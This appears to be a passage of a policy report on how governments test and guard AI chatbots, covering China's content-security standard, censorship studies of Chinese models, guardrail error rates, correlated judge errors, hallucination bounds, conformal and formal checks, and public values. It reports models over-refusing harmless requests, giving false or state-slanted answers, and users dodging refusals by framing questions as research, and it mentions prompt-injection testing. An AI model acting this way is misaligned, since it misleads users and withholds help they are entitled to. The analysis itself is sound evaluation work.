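The company compiles at least 10,000 keywords to help filter training data and screen what users type, and it updates them every week. It also writes at least 2,000 test questions and updates them every month. For the main test, people judge the model's answers to at least 1,000 of these questions, drawn at random. Software judges the answers to another draw of at least 1,000. In both cases, at least 90% of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks.

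A refusal contains almost none of those risks, so a model that declined every question could pass easily. The standard therefore adds two more banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. The company draws at least 300 from each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. With 300 questions in each set, that allows up to 15 errors per set.

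Unlike the US Department of Energy's neutrality clause, the 5% limit caps how often a model may refuse questions it should answer. Those questions must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. Asia Business Daily's *What Are President Xi Jinping's Achievements?* reported that the regulator set the limit to stop chatbots from evading all political topics.

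### What a 90% pass mark permits

If a company samples 1,000 answers, the model passes even if 100 of them contain prohibited content. The test questions deliberately cover the risks, so this doesn't mean that one in ten everyday answers would break the rules. The standard also applies the pass mark to the model's output before any filtering, so users might never see some of the failures.

The pass mark covers all 31 risks together, with no minimum for any one of them. If a bank of 2,000 questions has 50 on each kind of discrimination, a random draw of 1,000 will include about 25 on each. A model could fail all of the roughly 75 questions about sex, age and health discrimination, get everything else right and pass with 92.5%.

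*Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026), an independent test, measured how well ten models followed China's content rules. The five Chinese models averaged 89%, as did the five foreign ones. Claude 4.5 scored 98.3%, slightly above Alibaba's Qwen3 at 98.0%. The matching averages hide differences between the two groups, which were largest in the categories about the constitution and socialist values.

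The tests also don't require anyone to try to trick the model. A chatbot that refuses a direct question might answer the same question when a user presents it as academic research. The standard relies on companies to monitor users' questions for such attempts once the service is running.

### Who writes the questions and judges the answers

The company chooses the keywords, writes all three question banks and draws up its own procedure for deciding whether an answer contains a risk. TC260-003 lets it hire an outside assessor, but *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer by Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk, reported that almost nobody had done so. If a company tests its own model, TC260-003 requires the signatures of its legal representative and the managers responsible for the safety and legal parts of the assessment.

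The exact percentages therefore depend on judgements that the standard leaves open. Suppose a model fails outright on 80 of 1,000 questions, and another 40 of its answers give accurate but embarrassing facts, such as how polluted a river is. The model will score 92% if the reviewer accepts those facts, but 88%, a failing score, if the reviewer thinks they harm the national image.

The company also decides which questions go in each bank. It can fill the bank of questions the model should answer with easy ones about geography and festivals, and leave a difficult question about a recent protest out of both refusal banks. The model's refusal rate will then look excellent, however it responds when a user asks about the protest.

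In some places the 2025 standard gives companies more freedom than TC260-003 did. The earlier document required them to act, for example by suspending service, when a user entered prohibited material three times in a row or five times in a day. Companies can now set those limits themselves. The list of risks, the sizes of the banks and the two refusal rates appear in appendices marked "for reference". The 90% mark is the only one for a model's answers that remains in the main text.

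Regulators have discretion too. Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* describes the filing process, based on interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. The company submits its keywords and test questions and gives the provincial office of the CAC accounts for testing the model. Officials or their contractors then test it with their own unpublished questions. If they dislike the answers, the company retrains the model and tries again, sometimes several times. One lawyer said a company can't really fail, but it can be stuck in this loop for a long time.

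Angela Zhang, a legal scholar, has described this process as registration, while the policy researcher Matt Sheehan thinks regulators treat it more like licensing. Sheehan's description fits the lawyers' accounts better, since a company can't launch until officials approve its answers. The procedures were changing quickly in 2024 and may work differently now.

### How Chinese models answer political questions

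*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) is the most detailed comparison. Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to 2023 and 2025 versions of four Chinese models and five American ones. They drew the questions from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. They asked almost every model each question in 100 separate conversations.

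When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 2.8% of the time. When the Chinese models did answer, their replies were shorter on average.

Some answers were also false. Pan and Xu counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it left out the key facts. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models, though two other Chinese models did no worse than GPT. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. A user who had never heard of Liu would have no reason to suspect censorship.

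DeepSeek's 36% refusal rate doesn't show that it broke the 5% limit, because most of the questions were about dissidents, protests and repression, which a company would probably put in its bank of questions to refuse. On 30 less sensitive questions, the Chinese models refused much less often. But some refusals were on harmless subjects. DeepSeek declined to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

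The comparison can't prove that regulation caused the gap. Censorship has removed much political material from the Chinese internet, so a model trained on what remains may know less. Pan and Xu checked this by also asking the questions in English. Every model refused more often in Chinese, but that difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. The version of ChatGLM they tested came out before the 2023 measures took effect, and it refused far less than the later Chinese models. This is consistent with an effect of regulation, but ChatGLM also has academic origins, which may have made its developers less restrictive.

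Foreign models show some of the same patterns without going through China's tests. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a study in *Nature* that found Chinese state media in training data. Researchers gave a Llama model extra training on 6,400 state-scripted news items, and its answers became more favourable to Beijing nearly 80% of the time. In separate tests by Meta's Oversight Board, Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but produced all five about Donald Trump.

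A stronger design changes only one detail of a request, as the tests for sex bias did. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models political requests that differed only in whether they were set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented country. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse the version set in China. They were also more likely to refuse requests that would help people organise than requests that only expressed an opinion, even for peaceful gatherings that supported the government.

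The national standard doesn't list peaceful rallies in support of the government as a risk. Liu and colleagues suggest that a company might refuse more than the rules demand because it risks punishment if it lets too much through and has less to fear from refusing too much. The 5% cap was meant to correct that imbalance, but it applies only to questions the company chose itself.

A lower refusal rate wouldn't necessarily mean less censorship. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) tested Chinese models that take images as well as text, and scored refusals separately from answers that favoured the official narrative. A model could stop refusing and still call detention "vocational training". That answer would probably pass all the standard's tests, because it isn't a refusal and a reviewer in China would be unlikely to flag it as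 a risk.

### The case for a list

Defenders of the standard can argue that it gives companies legal certainty. The requirement to "uphold the Core Socialist Values" could mean almost anything, and a company that guessed wrong could lose its service. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, observed that TC260-003 gave the security assessment a clear standard. A small company can now look up how many questions to write and what score to aim for, while an American vendor trying to avoid "ideological dogmas" has no such target. Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek also helped draft the national standard, so the industry had a say in the rules.

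Companies can't be certain that meeting the standard's minimum numbers will be enough. NetEase, which sells compliance services, advises developers to write 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000 and to show a refusal rate of at least 97%, because provincial regulators often ask for more than the standard does. TelecomLive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that a small industry now coaches companies to pass the government's tests. Users can see a service's filing number, but the standard doesn't require companies to show them the keywords, test questions or marking rules.

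### The list decides what the value means

Reducing the core socialist values to a list of risks made them enforceable but changed what they require. The twelve ideals include democracy, freedom and friendship, but none of the eight risks under that heading requires an answer to promote them. All eight are prohibitions, mostly concerning threats to the state or public order. Equality appears mainly in a separate list of nine kinds of discrimination. For an engineer preparing a model for filing, upholding the values means avoiding those risks in 90% of sampled answers.

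The standard tells companies to reduce errors but sets no general pass mark for accuracy, which makes accuracy easier to neglect. If a chatbot told a pensioner the wrong retirement age, a reviewer might class the answer as "false and harmful information", but the standard doesn't require any test questions about pensions. The guidelines for government departments do address such mistakes, suggesting human review, live checks on answers and comparisons between several models to prevent hallucinations, but they set no limit on the number of wrong answers.

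## What guardrails can and cannot guarantee

Most of the operators and companies in the earlier cases could cite a check their system had passed. New York's technology office had a figure of 95% accuracy, Chinese companies have a 90% pass mark, and GOV.UK Chat runs a second check on each draft answer before the user sees it. None of these is a guarantee, and the Government Digital Service concedes that no application built on a language model is "completely foolproof". A pass proves less if the check is often wrong, or if it is wrong on the same answers as the chatbot.

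### Counting a guardrail's mistakes

A guardrail is a classifier, meaning that it sorts answers into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Each of its two errors has a rate:

false positive rate = good answers blocked / all good answers

false negative rate = bad answers let through / all bad answers

Suppose a chatbot drafts 10,000 answers, of which 1,000 are bad, and a guardrail blocks 80% of the bad answers and 5% of the good ones.

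| | Blocked | Shown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Good answers | 450 | 8,550 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,250 | 8,750 | 10,000 |

Users now see 200 bad answers among 8,750, or about 2.3%, down from 10%. But 450 people who should have had an answer didn't get one.

On a better chatbot, the same guardrail lets fewer bad answers through, but a larger share of its blocks are mistakes. If only 100 of the 10,000 drafts are bad, 20 of them get through, about 0.2% of what users see. The guardrail stops the other 80 but also blocks 495 good answers, so 86% of its blocks are mistakes. An operator who improves the model without adjusting the threshold may end up with a guardrail that mostly blocks good answers.

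A single accuracy figure doesn't show how often a guardrail lets bad drafts through or how often it blocks good ones. An agency needs both error rates, measured on text like its own. GovTech argues in its guidance that if a guardrail detects obscene language with 95% accuracy, the whole system is at least 95% safe. That is true only in the weak sense that the guardrail misjudges 5% of drafts, so the obscene drafts it lets through can't exceed 5% of the total. But if only 5% of drafts contain obscene language, a guardrail that never blocks anything is also 95% accurate.

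The 80% and 5% in the example are assumptions, and recent measurements vary widely with the task. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) tested programs that check whether a model's output follows its instructions. Every existing checker it used for comparison had a rate of around 10% for at least one of the two errors. Finding mistakes in longer documents is harder. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and documentation. Two reviews by the model that had written the pieces found only 42.7% of the errors.

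### When two checks make the same mistake

The operator could add a second check that is exactly as good as the first and block any draft that either one rejects.

| | Bad answers shown | Good answers blocked | Bad share of answers shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 200 | 450 | 2.3% |
| Two checks with independent errors | 40 | about 878 | 0.5% |
| Two checks with fully shared errors | 200 | 450 | 2.3% |

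If the errors are independent, the second check catches 80% of the 200 bad answers that the first one missed. If both checks miss the same answers, the second achieves nothing. For anything in between, let e be the share of bad answers that each check misses and φ the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. Then

share that both miss = e² + φe(1 − e)

Two language models are likely to share errors because they were trained on much the same text. If more web pages in that text give last year's tax rate than the current one, the model that writes the answer may give the old rate and the model that checks it may approve it. An ambiguous sentence on an official page can also lead both models to the same error.

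*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often more than 350 models made the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so better models may not solve the problem. Shared errors also distort evaluation, because a model acting as judge marks a wrong answer correct if it would have made the same mistake.

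Larger panels don't help much. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, which is close to what a groundedness check does. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. For k judges with average correlation φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The nine judges therefore gave about as much information as 2.2 independent judges would have. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so a panel should do better on a plain question about a savings limit. If the two checks in the worked example had the same correlation of 0.39, they would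 let through about 103 bad answers, roughly halfway between the best and worst cases.

Other results are more encouraging. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. Some overlap would occur by chance, since even the two independent checks above would have 40 misses in common out of 360, or 11%. In Song's experiment, replacing one of the two reviews with one by another developer's model raised the share of errors found from 42.7% to 56.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from a more capable reviewer rather than from the difference between reviewers. Using a different type of software isn't a sure remedy either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026)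 found correlated errors even between language models and another type of judge.

A checker from a different developer is probably worth having, but multiplying the two models' miss rates doesn't give a combined rate reliable enough to publish, because both may miss the same errors. The models that write and check GOV.UK Chat's answers may well share more errors than two unrelated models would, since both appear to come from Anthropic. An operator can measure the overlap by planting known errors in a few hundred answers and counting how many get past both models.

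### Singapore's shared guardrails

Singapore's GovTech offers layered checking as a shared service called Sentinel, which agencies can connect to their own chatbots. According to GovTech's *Features & Roadmap*, Sentinel screens both questions and answers, using a library of guardrails from GovTech and outside suppliers. It also tests systems for risks such as data leaks and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model inside ordinary-looking text.

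GovTech compares layered guardrails to slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice covers some of the holes in the others. It suggests tuning each guardrail to block few good answers and relying on the combination to catch more of the bad ones. The arithmetic above supports tuning them this way, because adding a second independent check nearly doubled the number of good answers blocked. But the combination catches more bad answers only if the guardrails miss different ones.

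Local guardrails may help with that. GovTech built LionGuard, a filter for harmful content, because a filter trained on the general internet can misread Singaporean terms. A filter trained on local material should also make different mistakes from a general one, though an agency would have to test this.

GovTech recommends that agencies set their thresholds to catch as much harmful text as possible in health care and to avoid needless blocks in customer service. If a guardrail gives 100 texts a score of 0.5 for harm, about 50 of them should be harmful, but GovTech warns that most models don't meet this standard as supplied. Until staff have adjusted the scores, they can't assume that a threshold of 0.66 corresponds to a 66% chance of harm.

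Sharing a service also spreads its faults. An improvement to Sentinel can reach every agency that uses it, and so can a blind spot.

### What a clean test record proves

The Government Digital Service's record of 508 failed attempts to trick GOV.UK Chat doesn't prove that no attempt can succeed. If each attempt had a probability p of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance of 508 failures in a row would be (1 − p)⁵⁰⁸. This falls to 5% when

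p = 1 − 0.05^(1/508) ≈ 0.0059

The record therefore rules out a success rate above about 0.6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. At that rate, 10,000 similar attempts would include about 59 successes. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts with no guardrail failures, and lowering it to 0.01% would take about 30,000.

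The bound applies only to similar attempts, and members of the public who try to break a pilot system are not a random sample of future attackers. A determined attacker learns from each refusal, and a method that works once can spread online within hours. The bound also covers only attempts that the team recognised, so a subtle one that succeeded may have been missed. It does not cover ordinary wrong answers.

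The same caution applies to accuracy figures. If GOV.UK Chat's 90% accuracy came from a random sample as large as the app pilot's 1,338 reviewed answers, the margin of error would be about 1.6 percentage points either way. But a subject that made up 5% of the questions would have only 67 reviewed answers and a margin of about 7 points, which is too wide to show whether the chatbot is safe to use for a subject such as Guardian's Allowance. Neither margin accounts for mistakes by the assessors.

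Chance also affects whether a model passes China's test, which requires acceptable answers to 90% of the questions. A model that gives acceptable answers to 89% of the questions in a large bank should fail, but it would pass about one time in six if tested on 1,000 of them drawn at random.

### Whether models have to hallucinate

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that calibrated models will hallucinate about arbitrary facts, which no rule could predict, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. Operators therefore can't treat this kind of hallucination in such models as a bug and wait for a fix.

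Suppose 20% of the facts of this kind in the training text appear only once. A standard statistical estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing, then implies that about 20% of the facts in any new text of the same sort will be absent from the training text. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match real frequencies, as when it rains on 30% of the days with a forecast 30% chance of rain. A calibrated model must therefore put roughly 20% of its probability on statements that were not in its training text. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and far more of them are false, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods.

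In symbols, for at least 99% of possible training sets,

hallucination rate ≥ M − C − 300F/H − 7/√n

where M is the share of facts that appear exactly once, C measures how far the model is from calibration, F is the number of true facts, H is the number of similar but false statements, and n is the number of training documents. The proof assumes training text without errors, no more than one fact per document, and a model that writes without any question to answer. It also assumes that unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without this last assumption the bound becomes empty once the training collection is large enough.

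The constants matter too. A person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so for birthdays the third term is 300/364, or 0.82, and the formula proves nothing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derived a tighter version that also allows for questions and for the reply "I don't know":

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − C

Here s is the share of training examples whose question is answered only once in the training data, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. If s were 20% and N were 100 million, a perfectly calibrated model would get at least 18% of birthdays wrong.

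The theorem may apply to the opening hours of one benefits office, which might appear only once in the training text. But a national savings limit appears on many pages, and the theorem doesn't imply that a model must get it wrong. Kalai and Vempala also found no clear statistical argument that a model must contradict a document it has been given, because software can compare the answer with the document and remove the mistake. The theorem is therefore a good reason to use retrieval, but it doesn't show that a chatbot with retrieval must fail.

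Developers also train models further after this stage, partly to make them more truthful. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist because of how models are scored. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right gains 0.3 points on average by guessing and none by admitting doubt. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting doubt. Agencies that judged their chatbots by how rarely they replied "I don't know" created the same incentive to guess.

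Their remedy is to penalise errors and state the penalty in advance. If the model should answer only when it is more than t confident, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. For a probability p of being right, the expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, and the guess with a 30% chance loses 6 points on average. A benefits department could choose a high t for answers that tell someone not to apply. This depends on the model's confidence being a fair guide to its accuracy, which the department can test by comparing error rates at several values of t.

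*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that fundamental limits and flawed data guarantee some baseline rate of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues answer such claims with the counterexample of a system that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". That system never hallucinates. This seems to refute the claim that every system must hallucinate, but such a system is close to the preset chatbots that language models replaced. A system that has to attempt every question the public might ask will make some errors. An operator can choose how many questions the system leaves unanswered.

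Recent experiments suggest that it can be worthwhile to have a model decline some questions so that it gives fewer wrong answers. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, especially in larger models. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) combined instructions with a separate mechanism for declining, and cut hallucinations to between 0% and 4%. With this combination, two of its three models declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. Its main test had only 50 items and the models were old, so these rates are a rough guide at best.

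### A guarantee that holds on average

Conformal methods let an operator choose an error rate and then prove that the system stays within it. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, adapted them to text. Suppose a benefits department wants at least 90% of its answers to be free of false claims:

1. Staff collect 99 typical questions, have the chatbot answer them, and split each answer into separate claims.
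2. A program scores each claim for how likely it is to be true, and people mark which claims really are true.
3. For each answer, staff find the lowest cut-off at which every claim scoring above it is true.
4. They sort the 99 cut-offs from lowest to highest and adopt the 90th.
5. When a new question arrives, the software deletes every claim that scores at or below that cut-off.

The reasoning behind step 4 is short. If the new question resembles the old ones, its own ideal cut-off is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order of all 100. The chance that it is no higher than the 90th is at least 90%, and in that case every claim left in the answer is true. If α is the error rate that the operator will tolerate, the guarantee is

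P(every remaining claim is true) ≥ 1 − α

In the heating grant example, the software might keep "the savings limit is £16,000", which scored 0.97, and delete "the money will reach you within four weeks", which scored 0.55. The method works with any model, and the proof holds even if the scores are poor, but the software then deletes more true claims.

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the guarantee is an average over all questions. If 80% of questions are about driving licences and 95% of those answers are clean, the department can meet a 90% target with only 70% clean answers on everything else. It could set a separate cut-off for each subject, but it would need enough marked examples in each.

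In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the method on systems that answer from documents. With strict targets, the filter often deleted so much that nothing useful remained, and an empty answer counts as true. The share of answers with no false claims could fall below the promised level when they set the cut-off using one model's claims and applied it to another's, or when they inserted plausible falsehoods into the answers. In a government service, a new model, or a new government budget that changes what people ask about, can therefore void the guarantee without any visible sign. Small specialised models scored claims about as well as large ones while using less than a hundredth of the computation.

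Deleting claims can also make an answer misleading. If the filter removes "unless you live in Scotland" because its score is low, the answer can mislead readers in Scotland even if every remaining sentence is true. If staff mark claims as true by comparing them with official pages, they will also mark a false claim as true when the page contains the same error.

The meaning of such a guarantee depends on whether the percentage is a share of all questions or only of those the system answers. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) notes that some methods limit the share of all questions that get a wrong answer. A chatbot that answers 10 questions out of 100 and gets 5 wrong meets a 5% limit of this kind, even though half its answers are false.

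### Checking answers against encoded rules

Formal checking promises more than an average. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a version on Bedrock, the platform that GOV.UK Chat also uses. As AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains, the customer uploads a document, and software turns it into logical rules and a list of variables. For the heating grant, a rule might be

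eligible if and only if savings ≤ 16,000

When the woman with £12,000 asks her question and the chatbot drafts a "no", a language model translates the exchange into savings = 12,000 and eligible = false. A solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, then proves that these values contradict the rule. The check doesn't block the draft, so the operator has to decide whether to withhold it or have the model rewrite it.

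The check tests an answer only against what its variables capture. In an example from AWS, it might accept the claim that a student with a fake doctor's note may hand in homework late, if no variable records whether a note is genuine. A promise that the heating grant will arrive within four weeks would pass too if the rules didn't mention payment times. The service also works only in English, so it wouldn't help the Polish speaker.

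The larger weakness is translation into formulas. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found that models produced formulas with valid grammar more than 90% of the time. The formulas had the right meaning in 44% to 86% of cases for a logic that describes sequences of events, and in 25% to 34% for a language used in planning. A solver accepts a well-formed formula even if its meaning is wrong, and any proof based on that formula gives false assurance. A benefits office would need a different language from these two, but the gap between grammar and meaning is likely to exist there too.

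Legal text adds another difficulty because people read it with unwritten assumptions. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) had five models decide whether statements followed from real confidentiality agreements. They first relabelled a set of examples by strict logic and found that 89 statements originally labelled as following from or contradicting the contract did neither without an extra assumption. One agreement covered all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed". A lawyer would take that to include speech, but a logic solver can't without an added rule that speech is a form of disclosure.

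Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 63% of the answers right when it just read the text, 75% when it translated the text and a solver did the reasoning, and 83% when it translated the text and then predicted the solver's result. But with the last method, the models often reported conclusions that didn't match what the solver found, so an operator couldn't truthfully call those answers proved.

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) offers a partial remedy, tested on two Texas legal codes. A model translates a rule into logic, translates the logic back into English, and then translates that English into logic. If a solver finds the two formulas equivalent, the translation is more likely to be faithful. But shared errors are a problem here too, because a model that misreads a rule the same way twice would also pass.

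Lawyers can review the encoded rules before launch, but not the translation of each conversation, which happens while the user waits. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) claims up to 99% accuracy at "detecting correct responses", but that figure doesn't measure how many incorrect responses also pass.

### Taking the decision away from the model

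The remaining option is to use an ordinary program to work out the answer. In "rules as code", officials write a law as a program that calculates the result from a person's circumstances. The language model might direct the user to the right program and explain the result, but it doesn't determine who is eligible.

Governments have tried writing law as code for years. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), New Zealand began in 2018, Denmark has required new legislation to be suitable for digital use since the same year, and the French finance administration has coded parts of its tax law in Catala, a programming language designed for statutes. In 2020 the Australian state of New South Wales translated its regulation on community gaming into code, and its consumer agency used the code to build a compliance tool. Most of this work is still at the pilot stage and covers only precise rules,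 such as those for benefit eligibility and tax.

A calculator gives the same result for the same inputs and doesn't invent rules, but the people who write it can still misread the law. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) reports that a Catala version of French family benefits matched the official simulator and exposed a rule missing from OpenFisca, another program that models benefits. It adds that such tests usually compare one program with another, or with the administration's own code. If both contain the same misreading of the law, they give the same wrong result.

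Whether eligibility calculators are still more accurate than the best language models depends on the rules. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) compared a calculator with language models given the same British naturalisation rules and facts about applicants. On the English-language requirement, all the leading models it tested scored 100%, while the cheap GPT-5-nano scored 48.8%. A department with a strong model may therefore gain little accuracy from a calculator on simple rules like this one, but it would still gain decisions that anyone can repeat and trace to a clause.

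The cost of writing the code has limited the use of this approach, but that may be changing. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) concluded from the performance of OpenAI's o3 that models could soon write much of the code in advance. People could then test the program before anyone relied on it, which they can't do with an answer that a model writes on the spot.

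Errors can still enter through the figures given to the calculator or the wording of its result. If the law counts a couple's joint savings and the woman mentions only her own £12,000, the calculator will apply the rules correctly to the wrong amount. A form with a separate field for each figure is safer than a model that picks the figures out of a conversation. The final wording should come from a template, so that the model can't change a "no" to a "probably".

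### Which faults each safeguard can catch

The table applies these findings to the faults in the earlier cases. "Prevented" assumes that staff encoded the rules correctly, that the system captured the user's facts correctly, and that the operator withholds every answer that fails. "Invisible" means the safeguard cannot detect the fault. For outdated or false pages, the last two columns hold only if staff encode the law itself and keep it current. Making any of the first four safeguards stricter tends to increase over-refusal.

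| Fault | Pattern filter | Second model reading one answer | Conformal filter | Formal check | Calculator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbroken 16-digit card number | Prevented | Reduced | Invisible | Invisible | Invisible |
| Wrong savings limit | Invisible | Reduced | Reduced | Prevented | Prevented |
| Made-up payment date | Invisible | Reduced | Reduced | Invisible unless encoded | Invisible unless encoded |
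| Missing exception | Invisible | Reduced | Invisible | Reduced | Prevented |
| Official page outdated or false | Invisible | Invisible | Invisible | Reduced | Reduced |
| Unequal treatment | Invisible | Invisible | Invisible | Invisible | Reduced |
| Political slant | Invisible | Reduced | Invisible | Invisible | Invisible |
| Over-refusal | Invisible | Invisible | Invisible | Invisible | Reduced |

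## Why a government's values are hard to specify precisely

An eligibility calculator works because parliament has already settled the rule it applies. A rule such as "savings of £16,000 or less" means the same thing to a lawyer, a programmer and an applicant for a heating grant. The instruction "answer impartially" sets no such threshold, and people who agree that a public service should be impartial often disagree about which answers are impartial.

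### Five meanings of "public values"

*Public Values* (Jørgensen and Bozeman, 2007) lists 72 values that public bodies should serve, drawn from the research literature on public administration. Some form opposing pairs, such as openness and secrecy, or advocacy and neutrality, and a list cannot settle how to choose between them. The team behind GOV.UK Chat had to weigh openness against secrecy when it released most of its code but withheld its prompts.

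For a chatbot, it is more useful to sort the values by where they come from:

- **Enacted law** is what the constitution and the legislature have laid down.
- **Published policy** is what agencies have issued, such as orders, guidance and web pages.
- **Duties of office** are obligations such as impartiality and candour, which bind officials whoever is in power.
- **The official position** is what the government of the day says.
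- **What the public itself values** is known only roughly, through elections, surveys and consultations.

They differ on three American questions but not on the heating grant, where the law sets the limit, the guidance repeats it and nobody disputes it.

| Source of the value | Who won in 2020? | What is the name of the department at the Pentagon? | Do vaccines cause autism? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enacted law | Joe Biden | Department of Defense | No answer |
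| Published policy | Joe Biden, in official records | Department of Defense, with Department of War as a secondary title | The CDC page calls "they do not" unproven |
| Duties of office | Joe Biden, even if the president objects | Both names, with the status of each | Large studies have found no link |
| Official position | Donald Trump | Department of War | The president blames vaccines |
| What the public values | An honest count, though many Republicans doubt there was one | A name people recognise | Healthy children, and advice they can trust |

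The law is clearest on the election, because Congress counted the electoral votes in January 2021 and Biden won. But the official position has since changed. ABC News pointed out that Trump's own administration had called the 2020 election clean. A chatbot instructed to follow the official position could have given opposite answers about that election in 2020 and 2026.

The name of the Department of Defense is a matter of law and politics, not evidence. In September 2025 Trump signed an order that lets the department use "Department of War" as a secondary title. The order, published on the government's document website, govinfo, requires other agencies to accommodate the new title where it causes no legal confusion. It also keeps the statutory name in force until the law changes. On its launch day, America.gov answered that the Pentagon was the headquarters of the Department of Defense, which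 is legally correct but leaves out the title the president prefers. Republicans in both chambers of Congress voted for the renaming in earlier versions of the annual defence bill, but *Competing defense bills emerge* (Cole, 2026) reported in December that the latest House and Senate texts both omitted it. An accurate answer can give both names and explain their status, but a checker that accepts only one of them would reject it.

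No statute could settle whether vaccines cause autism, and published policy is a poor guide to the question. AUCD's *Leading Autism and Disability Organizations Statement on CDC's Vaccines and Autism Page* (2025) called the new statement on the CDC's page false, citing dozens of studies of millions of people over nearly three decades. Funk (2026), in *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement*, reported that the agency edited the page again in July 2026 but kept the disputed sentence. A chatbot might treat that wording as settled science, even though it had become an issue in a Senate confirmation. The next month, Trump blamed vaccines for a rise in autism and ordered changes to childhood vaccination. Seitz and Armour (2026), in *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls*, reported that the health secretary's own research had still produced no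 evidence of a link.

No simple instruction handles all three questions. A chatbot that followed the law would answer correctly about the election and the department's name but have no guidance on vaccines. One that followed published policy would mislead parents about vaccines. One that followed the evidence would do well on the election and vaccines, but no study can show what a department ought to be called. The duties of office come closest to handling all three, because a candid official would give the certified result, both names and the research findings. However, "be candid and impartial" is also the instruction that gives a programmer the least detail to work from.

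### From a principle to a threshold

Suppose a British department wants its heating grant chatbot to be impartial. Britain's Civil Service Code defines impartiality as acting solely on the merits of the case and "serving equally well governments of different political persuasions". US federal ethics rules use the word mainly to forbid preferential treatment of any private organisation or person. An American team working from the US rules might test the chatbot for unequal treatment but not for political slant.

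The department's staff then have to turn the principle into something software can apply.

| Step | Example | The choice | Who usually makes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | Serve governments of every party equally well | Which duties apply, and which comes first when they conflict | Parliament, ministers and senior officials |
| Written rule | "Do not praise or criticise a party's record" | Whether a true statement that flatters the government counts as praise | The team building the chatbot, perhaps with lawyers |
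| Labelled examples | People mark 1,000 replies as acceptable or not | Who marks them, and what happens when they disagree | The team or a contractor |
| Threshold | Block any reply that scores above 0.5 | How many good replies to lose for each bad one stopped | An engineer or data scientist |

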